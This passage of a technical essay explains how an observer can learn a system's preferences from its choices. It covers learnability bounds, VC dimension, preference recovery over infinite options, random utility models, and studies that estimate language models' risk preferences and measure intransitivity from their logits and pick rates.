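With this many menus, the chance that any bad ranking still fits is below δ, so the observer can use any ranking that fits.

For 20 tasks, ln 20! is about 42.3. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then *m* = (42.3 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 907 menus, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly one million menus that 20 tasks can form. For five tasks the formula gives 156, which is useless because there are only 26 menus and the observer could offer them all.

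These 907 random menus reveal much less of the ranking than the 19 well-chosen ones, which identify all of it. Suppose every menu that can be drawn from the 20 tasks is equally likely. About half of the menus contain the system's favourite task, which it then picks, and a quarter contain its second favourite but not its favourite. The observer can see that the ninth task ranks above the tenth only from a menu that contains both and none of the top eight. About one menu in 1,024 does, so a sample of 907 will often have none. Only one of the roughly one million possible menus shows which of the bottom two tasks ranks higher.

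The observer can still make good predictions, because the order of the lower tasks rarely matters. Someone who knew only the system's top five tasks, in order, could predict 97% of its picks from menus drawn this way. If the menus were all pairs, the lower tasks would matter as much as the higher ones, so knowing the top five would help much less. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how many random menus of a fixed size it takes to learn the choices of a system that follows a ranking. The difficulty is that finding some options' positions takes a very large number of observations.

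### Kalai's theorems

In the formula above, ln *n*! grows slightly faster than the number of options, from about two per option for 20 options to about six per option for 1,000. Kalai's *Learnability and rationality of choice* (2003) proves that O(*n*) examples are enough, so for fixed ε and δ the number needed grows at most in proportion to the number of options. The simple derivation overestimates because it counts every ranking separately, even though many rankings lead to nearly the same picks.

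For pairs, the reason comes from the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of menus for which every possible combination of picks fits some ranking. The pairs {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} and {D, E} are one such set, since all 16 combinations of picks fit a ranking. No set of five pairs works, because five pairs among five tasks must contain a loop, such as {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, and no ranking fits picks of A over B, B over C and C over A. The dimension is therefore four, or *n* − 1 in general, a result that Salant attributes to Kalai.

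Salant cites a general theorem that the number of examples needed lies between two multiples of this dimension. The example shows why there is a lower bound. If the observer only ever sees those four pairs, they can't infer anything about the pick from the fourth from the picks from the other three. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to *n*, and Kalai's result can be improved by at most a constant factor. Because O(*n*) leaves that constant unspecified, it does not give an actual number of menus, so an observer with 20 tasks would still use the figure of 907.

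Kalai also proves that no class of choice functions that treats the options alike is easier to learn than the class of all rankings. A class treats the options alike if swapping their names in any of its choice functions gives another choice function in the class. The class of all rankings meets this condition. The theorem doesn't cover a class that favours particular options, such as one containing only the alphabetical ranking, which takes no observations to learn because there is only one possible answer.

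The looser models in the previous section, such as limited attention and shortlisting, also treat the options alike, so none of them can be easier to learn than rankings. The observer therefore has a practical reason to try a ranking first, whether or not they expect the system to be rational. In an earlier discussion paper, *Learnability and Rationality of Choice* (2001), Kalai asks how far learnability could replace or reinforce the assumption of rationality in economics. Learnability seems better suited to reinforcing it, because the ease of learning rankings is not evidence that a particular system has one.

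### Checking that there is a ranking

So far we have assumed that the system follows a ranking. Suppose instead that it could have any of the choice functions counted in the previous section. Five tasks can form 26 menus, and even if the system's picks from 25 of them fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, its pick from the last one might not. To be certain, the observer has to offer every menu. A set of *n* options has 2^*n* subsets, and removing the empty set and the *n* single-option sets leaves 2^*n* − *n* − 1 menus.

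| | 5 options | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus to find the ranking, if there is one | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Menus to be certain that there is one | 26 | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |

Showing that there is *no* ranking can be much quicker, since two conflicting picks are enough.

Like the two pairs in the first section, the most efficient ways of finding a ranking do not test whether the system has one. The four picks from shrinking menus, or the seven from pairs, will fit some ranking even if the system chooses at random. A menu can reveal an inconsistency only if earlier picks have already ruled out one of its options, so a test needs some redundancy.

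Sampling makes it practical to check a ranking if the observer can accept less than certainty. The observer first finds a candidate ranking, then draws *m* new menus at random and checks whether the system's picks match it. If the system departs from the ranking on a share *v* of menus, the chance of seeing no departures in *m* independent draws is (1 − *v*)^*m*. This falls to 5% when *v* is about ln(20)/*m*, or roughly 3/*m*. So if every pick matches, the observer can say with 95% confidence that *v* is below about 3/*m*. That bound is about 5% for 60 menus and 0.1% for 3,000.

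Of the 907 menus in the earlier calculation, about 60 are needed to check a single ranking, and the other 847 are needed because the same data must also be used to choose among 20! rankings. An observer who can choose some of the menus could use 19 to find a candidate ranking and 60 random ones to check it. If all 60 picks match the candidate, these 79 menus support the same 95% accuracy at the same confidence as 907 random ones. But the observer must settle on the candidate before looking at the 60 test picks, because the 3/*m* bound no longer applies if they adjust the ranking to fit those picks.

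With 20 tasks, a violation rate of only 0.1% still allows more than 1,000 menus on which the system departs from its ranking. If there were only one such menu, the observer would have to offer nearly a million different menus to have a 95% chance of including it. The bound also counts all violations equally, which would matter if the one exception were the menu on which a bad choice did the most harm.

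The bound applies only to menus drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and the system could behave in any way on menus that never occur in the sample. Even a very low bound for pairs cannot rule out a system like the one that takes the task of middle length, whose picks fit a ranking until someone offers it three tasks.

Independence can fail too. Salant gives the example of a legislature that votes between the current policy and a new proposal. The winner becomes the current policy for the next vote, so each pair depends on the previous result. An AI agent whose choice of task affects which tasks it is offered next would raise the same problem, and 60 consecutive picks could reveal much less about its preferences than 60 independent ones.

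### Systems that decide by majority

There are many possibilities between assuming a ranking and assuming nothing. Salant studies a committee of three people who each have a ranking and choose between two options by majority vote. He notes that the results also apply to a single chooser with three criteria. Our system might rank the tasks separately by how short, easy and useful they are, then pick whichever of two tasks ranks higher on at least two of these criteria.

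Exact learning is as hard for this system as it would be with no assumption about its pairwise choices. Suppose all three criteria rank the tasks A, B, C, D, E, and the observer has seen every pair except {A, E}. It seems obvious that the system will pick A. But a system whose three criteria rank the tasks as follows would make the same nine picks and then choose E over A:

- A, B, C, D, E
- E, A, B, C, D
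- B, C, D, E, A

Salant shows that the same construction works for any pair, so in the worst case the observer has to see all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, even just to check that the choices contain no cycle.

If the system follows a known ranking, a teacher can show where a new task belongs with at most two of the system's picks, one against the task just above it and one against the task just below. If the system instead decides by majority, the teacher may need to show which task it picks when the new one is paired with each existing task.

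With seven or more tasks, the observer would need fewer examples if they could see how the system ranks the tasks on each criterion. Three rankings take 3(*n* − 1) examples, which means 57 instead of 190 for 20 tasks, but 12 instead of 10 for five. Salant's result is therefore a reason to look at the parts of a decision where possible, and not just its outcome.

Approximate learning is much easier. Salant proves that the number of random examples it needs grows only in proportion to *n*, as it does for rankings. Three rankings can combine in at most (*n*!)³ ways, far fewer than the 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible patterns of pairwise choices when *n* is large. The single exceptions that make exact learning so hard barely affect predictions unless the pair involved comes up often.

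"In proportion to *n*" can be misleading for small sets, however. Salant shows that the VC dimension for three criteria is between 3(*n* − 2) and 99*n*, but notes that a cruder bound, 3*n* log₂ *n*, is lower than 99*n* for any set of fewer than 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) options. Replacing *n*! with (*n*!)³ in the earlier formula gives about 2,600 random pairs for 20 tasks, which have only 190 distinct pairs. For 10,000 options, it gives about 4.9 million random pairs, compared with 50 million distinct pairs. Random sampling therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed only when the set of options is very large.

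Salant proves that the number of examples needed to learn a system's choices grows at least in proportion to the number of criteria or committee members that determine them, as long as that number is not too large relative to the number of options. A committee with enough members can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, so the choices an observer has seen place no limits on the rest. Kalai conjectured that choices which genuinely combine the preferences of a large society are never learnable from a reasonable number of examples.

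Salant identifies an exception for groups whose votes are never close. If every choice has the support of at least, say, 60% of the members, the number of examples needed is again proportional to *n*, however many members there are. A fairly small random sample of the members will usually make all the same choices as the whole group, so the observer only has to learn the sample's choices.

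## Preferences over infinitely many options

The methods described so far need more menus as the number of options grows, so none of them can find a complete ranking of infinitely many options. Yet many options involve a quantity, such as an amount of money, a probability, a delay or a number of lives saved. Even in whole cents, the sums from $0 to $100 form about 50 million pairs, and a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. An observer can only approximate a system's preferences over such options, by assuming that it treats similar options similarly.

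Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) ask when this works in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. They imagine an observer who offers more and more pairs and, after each choice, selects some preference that fits all the choices so far. These guesses may or may not approach the true preference. Unlike rankings, preferences here can contain ties. For example, a system that chooses a gamble instead of $30, but chooses $35 instead of the same gamble, should be indifferent between the gamble and some sum between $30 and $35.

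### How every finite data set can mislead

Suppose the system always prefers more money, and the observer offers sums of up to $100 but never $0. If the smallest sum so far is $1, the choices also fit a rival preference whose utility is 100 at $0, falls steadily to 0 at 50 cents, and then rises steadily to 100 at $100. This rival ranks $0 above $99, but no choice rules it out because every sum offered so far lies on the rising part. If the observer now offers 10 cents, a new rival with its low point at 5 cents will fit. However many choices the observer sees, some rival of this kind remains. The rivals never approach the true preference, because in the limit they make $0 tie with every other sum.

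Offering $0 as well would not solve the general problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2017), proves that whatever continuous preference the system has, other continuous preferences can fit all its choices so far and still converge to complete indifference. For example, they can give every sum on offer its correct utility but let utility swing up and down through its full range between neighbouring sums on offer. As the observer adds menus, the swings get narrower, so every sum gets closer and closer to sums of every possible utility.

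Infinite data would not have this problem. A preference is *continuous* if a system that strictly prefers *x* to *y* also prefers anything close enough to *x* to anything close enough to *y*. If the observer knew the system's choices between all fractions of a dollar, continuity would determine the rest. Finitely many choices leave gaps between the options, and a continuous preference can take any form inside a gap.

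### Conditions that rule this out

The swinging utilities all violate *monotonicity*, which for money means that more is better. An observer who assumes monotonicity can learn about many pairs from one choice. If the system picks $40 over a 50% chance of $100, it must strictly prefer $41 to a 49% chance of $100, even if it was indifferent between the first two. In general, if the system prefers *x* to *y*, the observer will eventually offer it a choice between something slightly worse than *x* and something slightly better than *y*. Once the system picks the option near *x*, every monotone preference that fits this choice must also rank *x* above *y*.

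Some kinds of options have no direction that everyone agrees is better. For instance, an observer who offers lotteries over tasks cannot assume that every system would rather write a crossword clue than sort names. Chambers and colleagues therefore use a more general condition, *local strictness*. A preference is locally strict if, whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there are options arbitrarily close to *x* and *y* such that the one near *x* is strictly better than the one near *y*. Suppose a system is indifferent between $33 and a 50% chance of $100. If it prefers more money, one extra cent breaks the tie. A system that was indifferent among all sums from $30 to $40 would fail the condition, because $33 and $34 tie and so do all the sums close to them.

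Local strictness alone is not enough. The rivals in the counterexample are all locally strict, but their limit is not, because it makes $0 tie with everything. The observer must therefore consider a *closed* set of preferences, one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Monotone preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity form such a set. So do all expected-utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes, except complete indifference. This second set covers lotteries over tasks. The menus must also eventually come arbitrarily close to every option, and any two options that appear in them must be offered together at some point.

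Under these conditions, the preferences that fit the choices all converge to the same one, however the observer selects among them. If the system has a preference in the set, that preference is the limit, so the observer doesn't need to guess its formula. For example, if the system discounts later payments exponentially, estimates from a much wider set will converge to exponential discounting. If they converge to something else, the system does not discount exponentially.

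The theorem also has a version for systems that make mistakes. The observer draws pairs at random from the whole range of options, and the system picks the option it prefers in each pair with a probability above one half. The error rate can vary from pair to pair, and the observer need not know it. The estimate is whichever preference in the set contradicts the fewest choices, which Chambers and colleagues call the Kemeny-minimising estimator. They prove that the probability of the estimate being within any given distance of the true preference approaches 1 as the number of choices grows.

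Their guarantee on speed is weak. For expected utility over *d* prizes, if the error rate stays clearly below one half, the number of choices that guarantees an error below η with confidence 1 − δ is at most proportional to

(1/η)^(8(*d* − 1)) × ln(1/δ)

With three prizes the exponent is 16, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 65,536. If mistakes become more likely as two options get closer in value, the exponent can rise to 20. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.75% only doubles the bound. The amount of data actually needed may be far smaller, but an observer could not use these figures to plan an experiment.

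### Why a utility function is harder to recover

Many utility functions represent the same preference, and a sequence of them can converge to a function that doesn't represent it. For example, for sums of money from $0 to $1, the utilities *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on all represent a preference for more money, and all run from 0 at $0 to 1 at $1. But at 50 cents they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero. They tend to zero at every other sum below $1 too, so the limit gives all those sums the same utility as $0.

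Choices between lotteries would distinguish the utilities in this particular sequence, because a system with utility *x*² accepts gambles that one with utility *x* refuses. But *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that expected utility has a similar problem. If *u* represents the system's preference over lotteries, so do 5 + *u*, 5 + *u*/2, 5 + *u*/3 and so on, yet these approach a constant 5, which represents complete indifference. Standardising the overall size of the utilities does not help, because the paper's own example keeps that size fixed. With finite data, a proof that a utility function is unique, apart from its zero and unit, is not enough to show that choices can reveal it, although decision theorists often treat it as enough.

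For lotteries over money, the observer can solve this problem by assigning a utility of 0 to the lowest sum and 1 to the highest. If the preferences are monotone and follow expected utility when the probabilities are known, the estimated utilities then converge whenever the estimated preferences do. The observer can also measure a lottery's utility in dollars by its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that the system ranks equal to the lottery. Certainty equivalents converge too.

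Chambers and colleagues also bound the error when choices are noisy and each option consists of *d* quantities. If the utility cannot change too steeply and the VC dimension is finite, the bound shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(2*d*)), where *n* is the number of choices. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices with two quantities and 64 times as many with three.

### How many choices a theory can always fit

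A theory about the preference can reduce the data needed. The size of the reduction depends on the theory's VC dimension, which is the largest number of choices it can fit no matter which options are chosen. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains VC dimension with the example of a theorist who wants to support her own theory and a sceptical journal editor. If the dimension is ten, she can find ten pairs of options for which her theory would fit any answers, so ten successes may be no evidence for it. With any eleven pairs, at least one possible set of answers would contradict the theory.

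If the theory is only that the system has some ordering of all sums of money, the dimension is infinite. The theorist can ask the system to choose between $1 and $2, between $3 and $4, between $5 and $6, and so on. Since no sum appears twice, every possible set of answers fits some ordering.

Basu and Echenique compare three more specific theories of choice when the probabilities are unknown. Each option pays an amount that depends on which of several states of the world is true. They assume the chooser values money in proportion to its amount, which leaves only the chooser's beliefs to identify.

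- Under *expected utility*, the chooser gives every state a probability and takes the option with the highest average payment.
- Under *max-min expected utility*, the chooser has a set of possible probability distributions and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest average.
- Under *Choquet expected utility*, the chooser gives a weight to every combination of states, and these weights need not add up as probabilities do.

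Economists developed the two looser theories because of choices like those in Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Expected utility cannot explain this, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half in the second urn.

| Theory | VC dimension with 10 states | VC dimension with 20 states |
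|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Max-min expected utility | infinite | infinite |

Max-min expected utility has dimension 2 with two states and infinite dimension with three or more. A single choice could still refute the theory, for example if a system took $1 in every state over $2 in every state. But no number of successes would convince an editor who has not checked the menus.

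The number of random choices needed for PAC learning is proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε. With ten states and 95% confidence, learning Choquet expected utility therefore takes roughly twenty times as many choices as learning expected utility. Max-min expected utility is not learnable with three or more states, because it is flexible enough to fit the observed choices and still predict new ones badly.

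This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which applies to max-min preferences because they are continuous and monotone. The theorem guarantees only that the estimates eventually get close. PAC learning requires a number of choices, fixed in advance, that is enough for every max-min preference and every way of drawing the menus. Basu and Echenique conclude that such flexible theories need further restrictions, such as a limit on the number of distributions needed to generate the chooser's set.

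*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) shows that assuming a formula for how a system values delayed payments can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a system chooses between payment plans that cover 1,000 days. If we know only that later payments count for less, the VC dimension is at least 999. If we also assume exponential discounting, where a payment's weight shrinks by the same factor each day, the dimension is at most 13. This is because the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in that factor and can change sign at most 999 times. For 14 choices, the sign changes divide the possible factors into at most 999 × 14 + 1 = 13,987 intervals, and the system's picks are the same throughout each interval. Since 14 choices have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns of picks, some patterns can't occur under any factor.

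A class of utility functions can have few parameters and still have a high dimension. The utility sin(*rx*) has only one parameter, *r*, but there are questionnaires of every length for which it can fit any set of answers, because a large enough *r* makes it rise and fall as often as necessary.

### Four choices between a gamble and a sure sum

Suppose a system chooses between various sure sums and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. We assume that it maximises expected utility and that its utility for *x* dollars is

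*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses this formula to measure attitudes to risk. A system with *r* = 0 chooses by average winnings, and one with a higher *r* is more averse to risk. If *r* is below 1, the gamble is worth 100 × 0.5^(1/(1 − *r*)) dollars to the system, so each choice shows whether *r* is above or below a threshold.

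| Sure sum | System picks | Range of *r* so far |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | the sure sum | above 0 |
| $25 | the gamble | 0 to 0.50 |
| $35 | the sure sum | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| $30 | the gamble | 0.34 to 0.42 |

The observer can keep narrowing the interval in this way. Chase and Prasad prove that, for a single discounting parameter, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The observer can also use the four choices to predict how the system values other gambles. For example, an 80% chance of $100 must be worth between $68 and $71 to this system.

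Without the formula, the same choices reveal much less. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $100 at 1, the 50% gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. The choices show only that the system's utility reaches 0.5 somewhere between $30 and $35. The 80% gamble is worth whatever sum has a utility of 0.8, and the choices hardly narrow down that sum.

| Assumption about the system | Value of an 80% chance of $100 |
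|---|---|
| Expected utility with the formula | $68 to $71 |
| Expected utility, prefers more money, averse to risk | $48 to $74 |
| Expected utility, prefers more money | $30 to $100 |

Risk aversion narrows the range because each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Utility is below 0.5 at $30, an average of less than 1/60 per dollar, so it cannot reach 0.8 before $48. It is also above 0.5 at $35 and equal to 1 at $100, and it cannot fall below the straight line between those points, so it must reach 0.8 by $74.

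If the observer assumes that the system maximises expected utility, they can predict some choices even without the formula. The system takes $35 over a 50% chance of $100, so it must also take a 50% chance of $35 over a 25% chance of $100, because halving both probabilities halves both expected utilities. If the observer assumes only that the system prefers more money and better odds, they can't predict this choice either.

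The formula's narrow range is useful only if the formula is right. If the system chose $60 over the 80% gamble, no value of *r* would fit all five choices, but another risk-averse utility function would.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study the middle case, where the utility has no formula but is increasing, risk-averse and not too steep. They allow for mistakes, citing evidence that people who face the same risky choice again are only about 75–85% consistent. The choices depend on the utility only at the payoffs in the lotteries, so the error bound depends on the largest gap between neighbouring payoffs. In the example, that gap runs from $50 to $100. Repeating the four menus would never determine the utility of $75, but offering $75 against gambles with different chances of $100 would.

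## Noisy choices, and utilities read from probabilities

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, because they usually pick each word at random according to a set of probabilities. Suppose a system can choose between writing the crossword clue (A) and sorting the names (B), and picks A 73% of the time. No ranking fits its picks exactly, since a system that followed one would always pick the same option. But the frequencies give a measure of how close the two options are, which consistent picks would not.

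### Scores with noise added

A *random utility model* gives each option a fixed score, adds random noise to every score each time the system chooses, and has the system pick the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the noise follows a normal distribution. The version that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 uses a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate with. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores, the probability of picking A over B is

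P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

Solving for the score difference gives *s*(A) − *s*(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)), which statisticians call the *log-odds*. If the system picks A over B 73% of the time, the score difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

The choice frequencies reveal only differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score would not change them. Those differences can be measured only relative to the noise. Doubling both the differences and the noise would leave the frequencies the same, so an observer cannot tell whether a system chooses consistently because its preferences are strong or because its noise is low. The observer can still learn that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, which required lotteries when choices had no noise.

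This measure of distance depends on the noise being equally large in every comparison. A system that reads numbers correctly might pick $10.01 over $10.00 every time, and the model would imply that one cent makes an enormous difference in value. The shape of the noise matters less, at least for close options. If the system picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that it will pick A over C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. For options four such steps apart, Bradley–Terry predicts that the system will pick the lower one 1.8% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 0.7%.

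Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 385 repeats (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², rounded up). When one option is chosen far more often than the other, the same number of repeats estimates the score difference much less precisely.

| Pick rate | Score difference | 95% margin after 385 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | ±0.20 |
| 73% | 1.0 | ±0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | ±0.31 |
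| 95% | 3.0 | ±0.47 |
| 99% | 4.6 | ±1.0 |

If the system picks A all 385 times, the best-fitting utility difference is infinite, and the observer can conclude only that the true difference is probably above 4.8. Finding out which option the system prefers can take far fewer repeats. If the system truly picks A 73% of the time, the majority of 11 picks identifies the preferred option 95% of the time, but if the true rate is 51%, reaching the same accuracy takes about 6,800 picks.

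### Linking the options together

Suppose the observer compares A with B and C with D, and finds a difference of 1.0 in each pair. The observer still can't tell whether A scores higher than C. All the options can be put on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects each option to every other. Comparing B with C would complete the chain here.

A chain of *n* options needs only *n* − 1 pairs, so 50 options need 49 of their 1,225 pairs. But the errors build up along the chain. If each link has a margin of ±0.2, the margin on the difference between two options is ±0.4 when they are four links apart and ±1.4 when they are at opposite ends of a chain of 50. Extra pairs reduce these errors and let researchers check whether the scores add up.

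With a limited number of picks, the network must also be connected in a stricter sense. If every option in one group beat every option it met from another group, the fit would keep improving however far apart the groups were placed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, met this problem in human answers to dilemmas about 60 people in the path of a self-driving car. The comparisons split the 60 into groups of 54 and 6, so Chawla and colleagues drew their items from the larger group. An alternative is to assume in advance that very large differences are unlikely, which always produces an answer. But where the data don't link two groups, the assumption determines the distance between them.

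### Reading the scores directly

Before choosing its next word, a language model gives every *token* in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* rule turns the logits *u* into probabilities:

P(*i*) = *e*^(*u*(*i*)/τ) / (sum of *e*^(*u*(*j*)/τ) over all tokens *j*)

The *temperature* τ controls the randomness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model. The model behaves as if it added noise from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to each logit and then picked the highest total. For two tokens, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits as scores. (Policies trained with a bonus for randomness can take the same form.)

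Anyone who can run an open model can read the difference between two logits in a single pass, without the 385 repeats. At temperature 1, a logit gap of 1.0 in favour of "A" over "B" means the model picks A in 73% of the cases where it answers A or B. At a temperature near zero, it would pick A every time, and only the logits would show that B was close.

The proof does not show that the model has preferences, because a softmax can produce any list of positive probabilities, including the output of an untrained network. Within one menu, the logits always put the options in a consistent order, so an observer can find inconsistency only by comparing menus. To turn logits into utilities, Buchanan and Foster assume that a logit equals the option's utility multiplied by a constant that does not change between prompts, plus an amount that is the same for every token in the prompt.

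### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open and five closed models on 170 imaginary financial portfolios, each described by an expected return (2% to 18%) and a standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures risk. Each model saw each pair of portfolios in both orders and had to answer with a single label. The researchers read the logits of the open models and mostly used 20 to 50 repeated answers per menu for the closed ones. They scored six conditions from 0 to 1.

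| Condition | What a model must do to satisfy it | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the labels offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.86–1.00 |
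| Reflexivity | Split its probability evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00–0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.12–0.92 |

The models did well on the conditions about the portfolios themselves but badly on those about how the menu presents them. On a single menu, a score of 0.12 for the last condition would mean that adding an inferior portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Such a change rarely reverses a clear preference, but it undermines the idea that logit gaps measure the strength of a preference. The transitivity scores average over both orders of each pair, so someone who offered each menu only once might see more cycles.

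Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility of *return* − β × (*return*² + *standard deviation*²), where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 8% and 20%. A model should prefer the safer one if its β is above 2/536, or about 0.0037. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B), which implies a preference for the riskier portfolio, to 0.011 for Ministral 3, which implies a preference for the safer one. β is a ratio of two effects on the same choices, so the unknown size of the noise cancels out.

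The wording of the prompt did affect the estimates of β. When the researchers replaced full sentences with a compact list, the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a far bigger difference than any between the twelve models. The estimate for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. A β estimated from one prompt may therefore describe the model fairly well or hardly at all, and finding out which requires testing other prompts.

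To check the method, the researchers trained a Llama model to choose as if β were 0.0045, then estimated β at 0.00456 from its choices on menus it had not seen in training. This suggests that the method can recover a utility function that has been trained into a model.

### Does the logit for "A" measure the value of option A?

Several things besides the option labelled "A" can raise or lower the logit for the token "A", including the option's position in the list. Suppose the crossword clue's logit is 3 higher than the names' when the clue is listed first and 1 higher when it is listed second. If being listed first adds the same amount to either task's logit, that amount is 1, and the clue's lead without it is the average, 2.

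Buchanan and Foster use this correction, but their results show that the bonus varies between sets of menus. For Qwen 3 (8B), they estimated a bonus of 0.3 for the first option on one set of menus and a penalty of about 1.0 on randomly drawn ones. Averaging the two orders still treats the options evenly, but the result may depend on which menus the observer uses.

Position influenced the seven open models most when the choice was close. The models picked the same position in both orders in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, in 14% of those that traded risk against return, and in 42% of those between portfolios with equal estimated utility. These counts, which come from the paper itself, contradict its claim that position matters only between identical portfolios, where it makes no difference to the outcome. Close choices also reveal the most about a model's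 risk aversion.

Even if a logit gap follows an option when its position changes, the gap may not measure the option's value. A model asked which of two cities is larger also produces a gap between "A" and "B", which reflects something like confidence in the answer. In the portfolio task, the gap could reflect how confident the model is about what a sensible investor would say. The logits look the same whether they reflect value or confidence, so the observer needs other evidence, such as whether the model makes the same choice when it has to act on it.

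The method also works only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the logits for its answer depend on the reasoning it happened to write, and its overall pick rate is an average over everything it might have written, so the observer has to go back to repeated sampling. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason first, the estimated position bias grew in size in all four, from 0.17 to 2.6 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Part of Llama's increase came from choosing more decisively in general, since its response to the portfolios also became almost five times as strong.

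### Splitting choices into a utility part and a cyclic part

If the scores of a random utility model explain a system's choices, the log-odds of picking A over B and B over C must add up to the log-odds of picking A over C. Suppose the system picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 62% of the time. The first two log-odds are each 1, so the third should be 2, but it is only 0.5.

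We can measure the mismatch by summing the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the log-odds came from scores, they would sum to zero. Dividing the 1.5 equally among the three steps gives a cyclic part of 0.5 per step. Subtracting this from each step leaves the utility part, which sums to zero around the loop.

| Pair | Log-odds | Utility part | Cyclic part |
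|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The utility part comes from the scores 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the least-squares fit to the three log-odds. The cyclic part is the remaining error. Mathematicians call this split a *Hodge decomposition*. It works for any number of options and is unique once the observer has decided how much weight to give each pair. The squares of the cyclic part add up to 0.75, which is one third of the 2.25 total for the log-odds.

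A cyclic part can come from sampling error alone. With 385 repeats per pair, the sum around this loop has a standard error of about 0.19, so a sum of 1.5 is almost certainly real. With 20 repeats per pair, the standard error is 0.85, and a sum of 1.5 could easily be chance.

A poor fit can also come from assuming the wrong curve for the noise. If Thurstone's model were true, the Bradley–Terry log-odds would not add up exactly even with unlimited data. To show that no scores can explain the choices, the observer needs a test that does not depend on the curve.

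### Strong stochastic transitivity

Such a test exists if the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every option's noise comes from the same distribution and one option's noise carries no information about another's. The probability of picking one option over another then depends only on the difference in their scores, and never falls as that difference grows. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The system must therefore pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C, a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. The pick rates of 73%, 73% and 62% violate this condition, whatever the noise curve.

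Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy the condition, using the term only for models whose scores have independent, identically distributed noise. Other random utility models can violate it. Suppose A and B always score exactly 1 and 0.9, while C scores 0 on average with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The system picks A over B every time but A over C only 84% of the time. Correlated noise can also produce a cycle. If a system chooses by drawing one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

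Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on 50 jokes (which is funnier?), 50 people in the path of a self-driving car (which should it sacrifice?), 50 US cities (which has more people?) and 50 radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life?). Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with the options labelled by random letters. The researchers measured how far the pick rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all sets of three items.

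Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To find out how much, the researchers fitted a rising curve that predicts each pick rate from the difference between the two items' average pick rates, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The models' shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones on all four tasks, even when the wording and order were held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

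The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, so a single ranking with noise still describes some cases very well. The test is also approximate because it uses average pick rates in place of the unknown scores, which is safest when the scores are close together. But i.i.d. noise looks like a poor assumption where the violations are larger, and many studies assume it when they fit utilities for real-world outcomes and tasks.

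### Several rankings in one model

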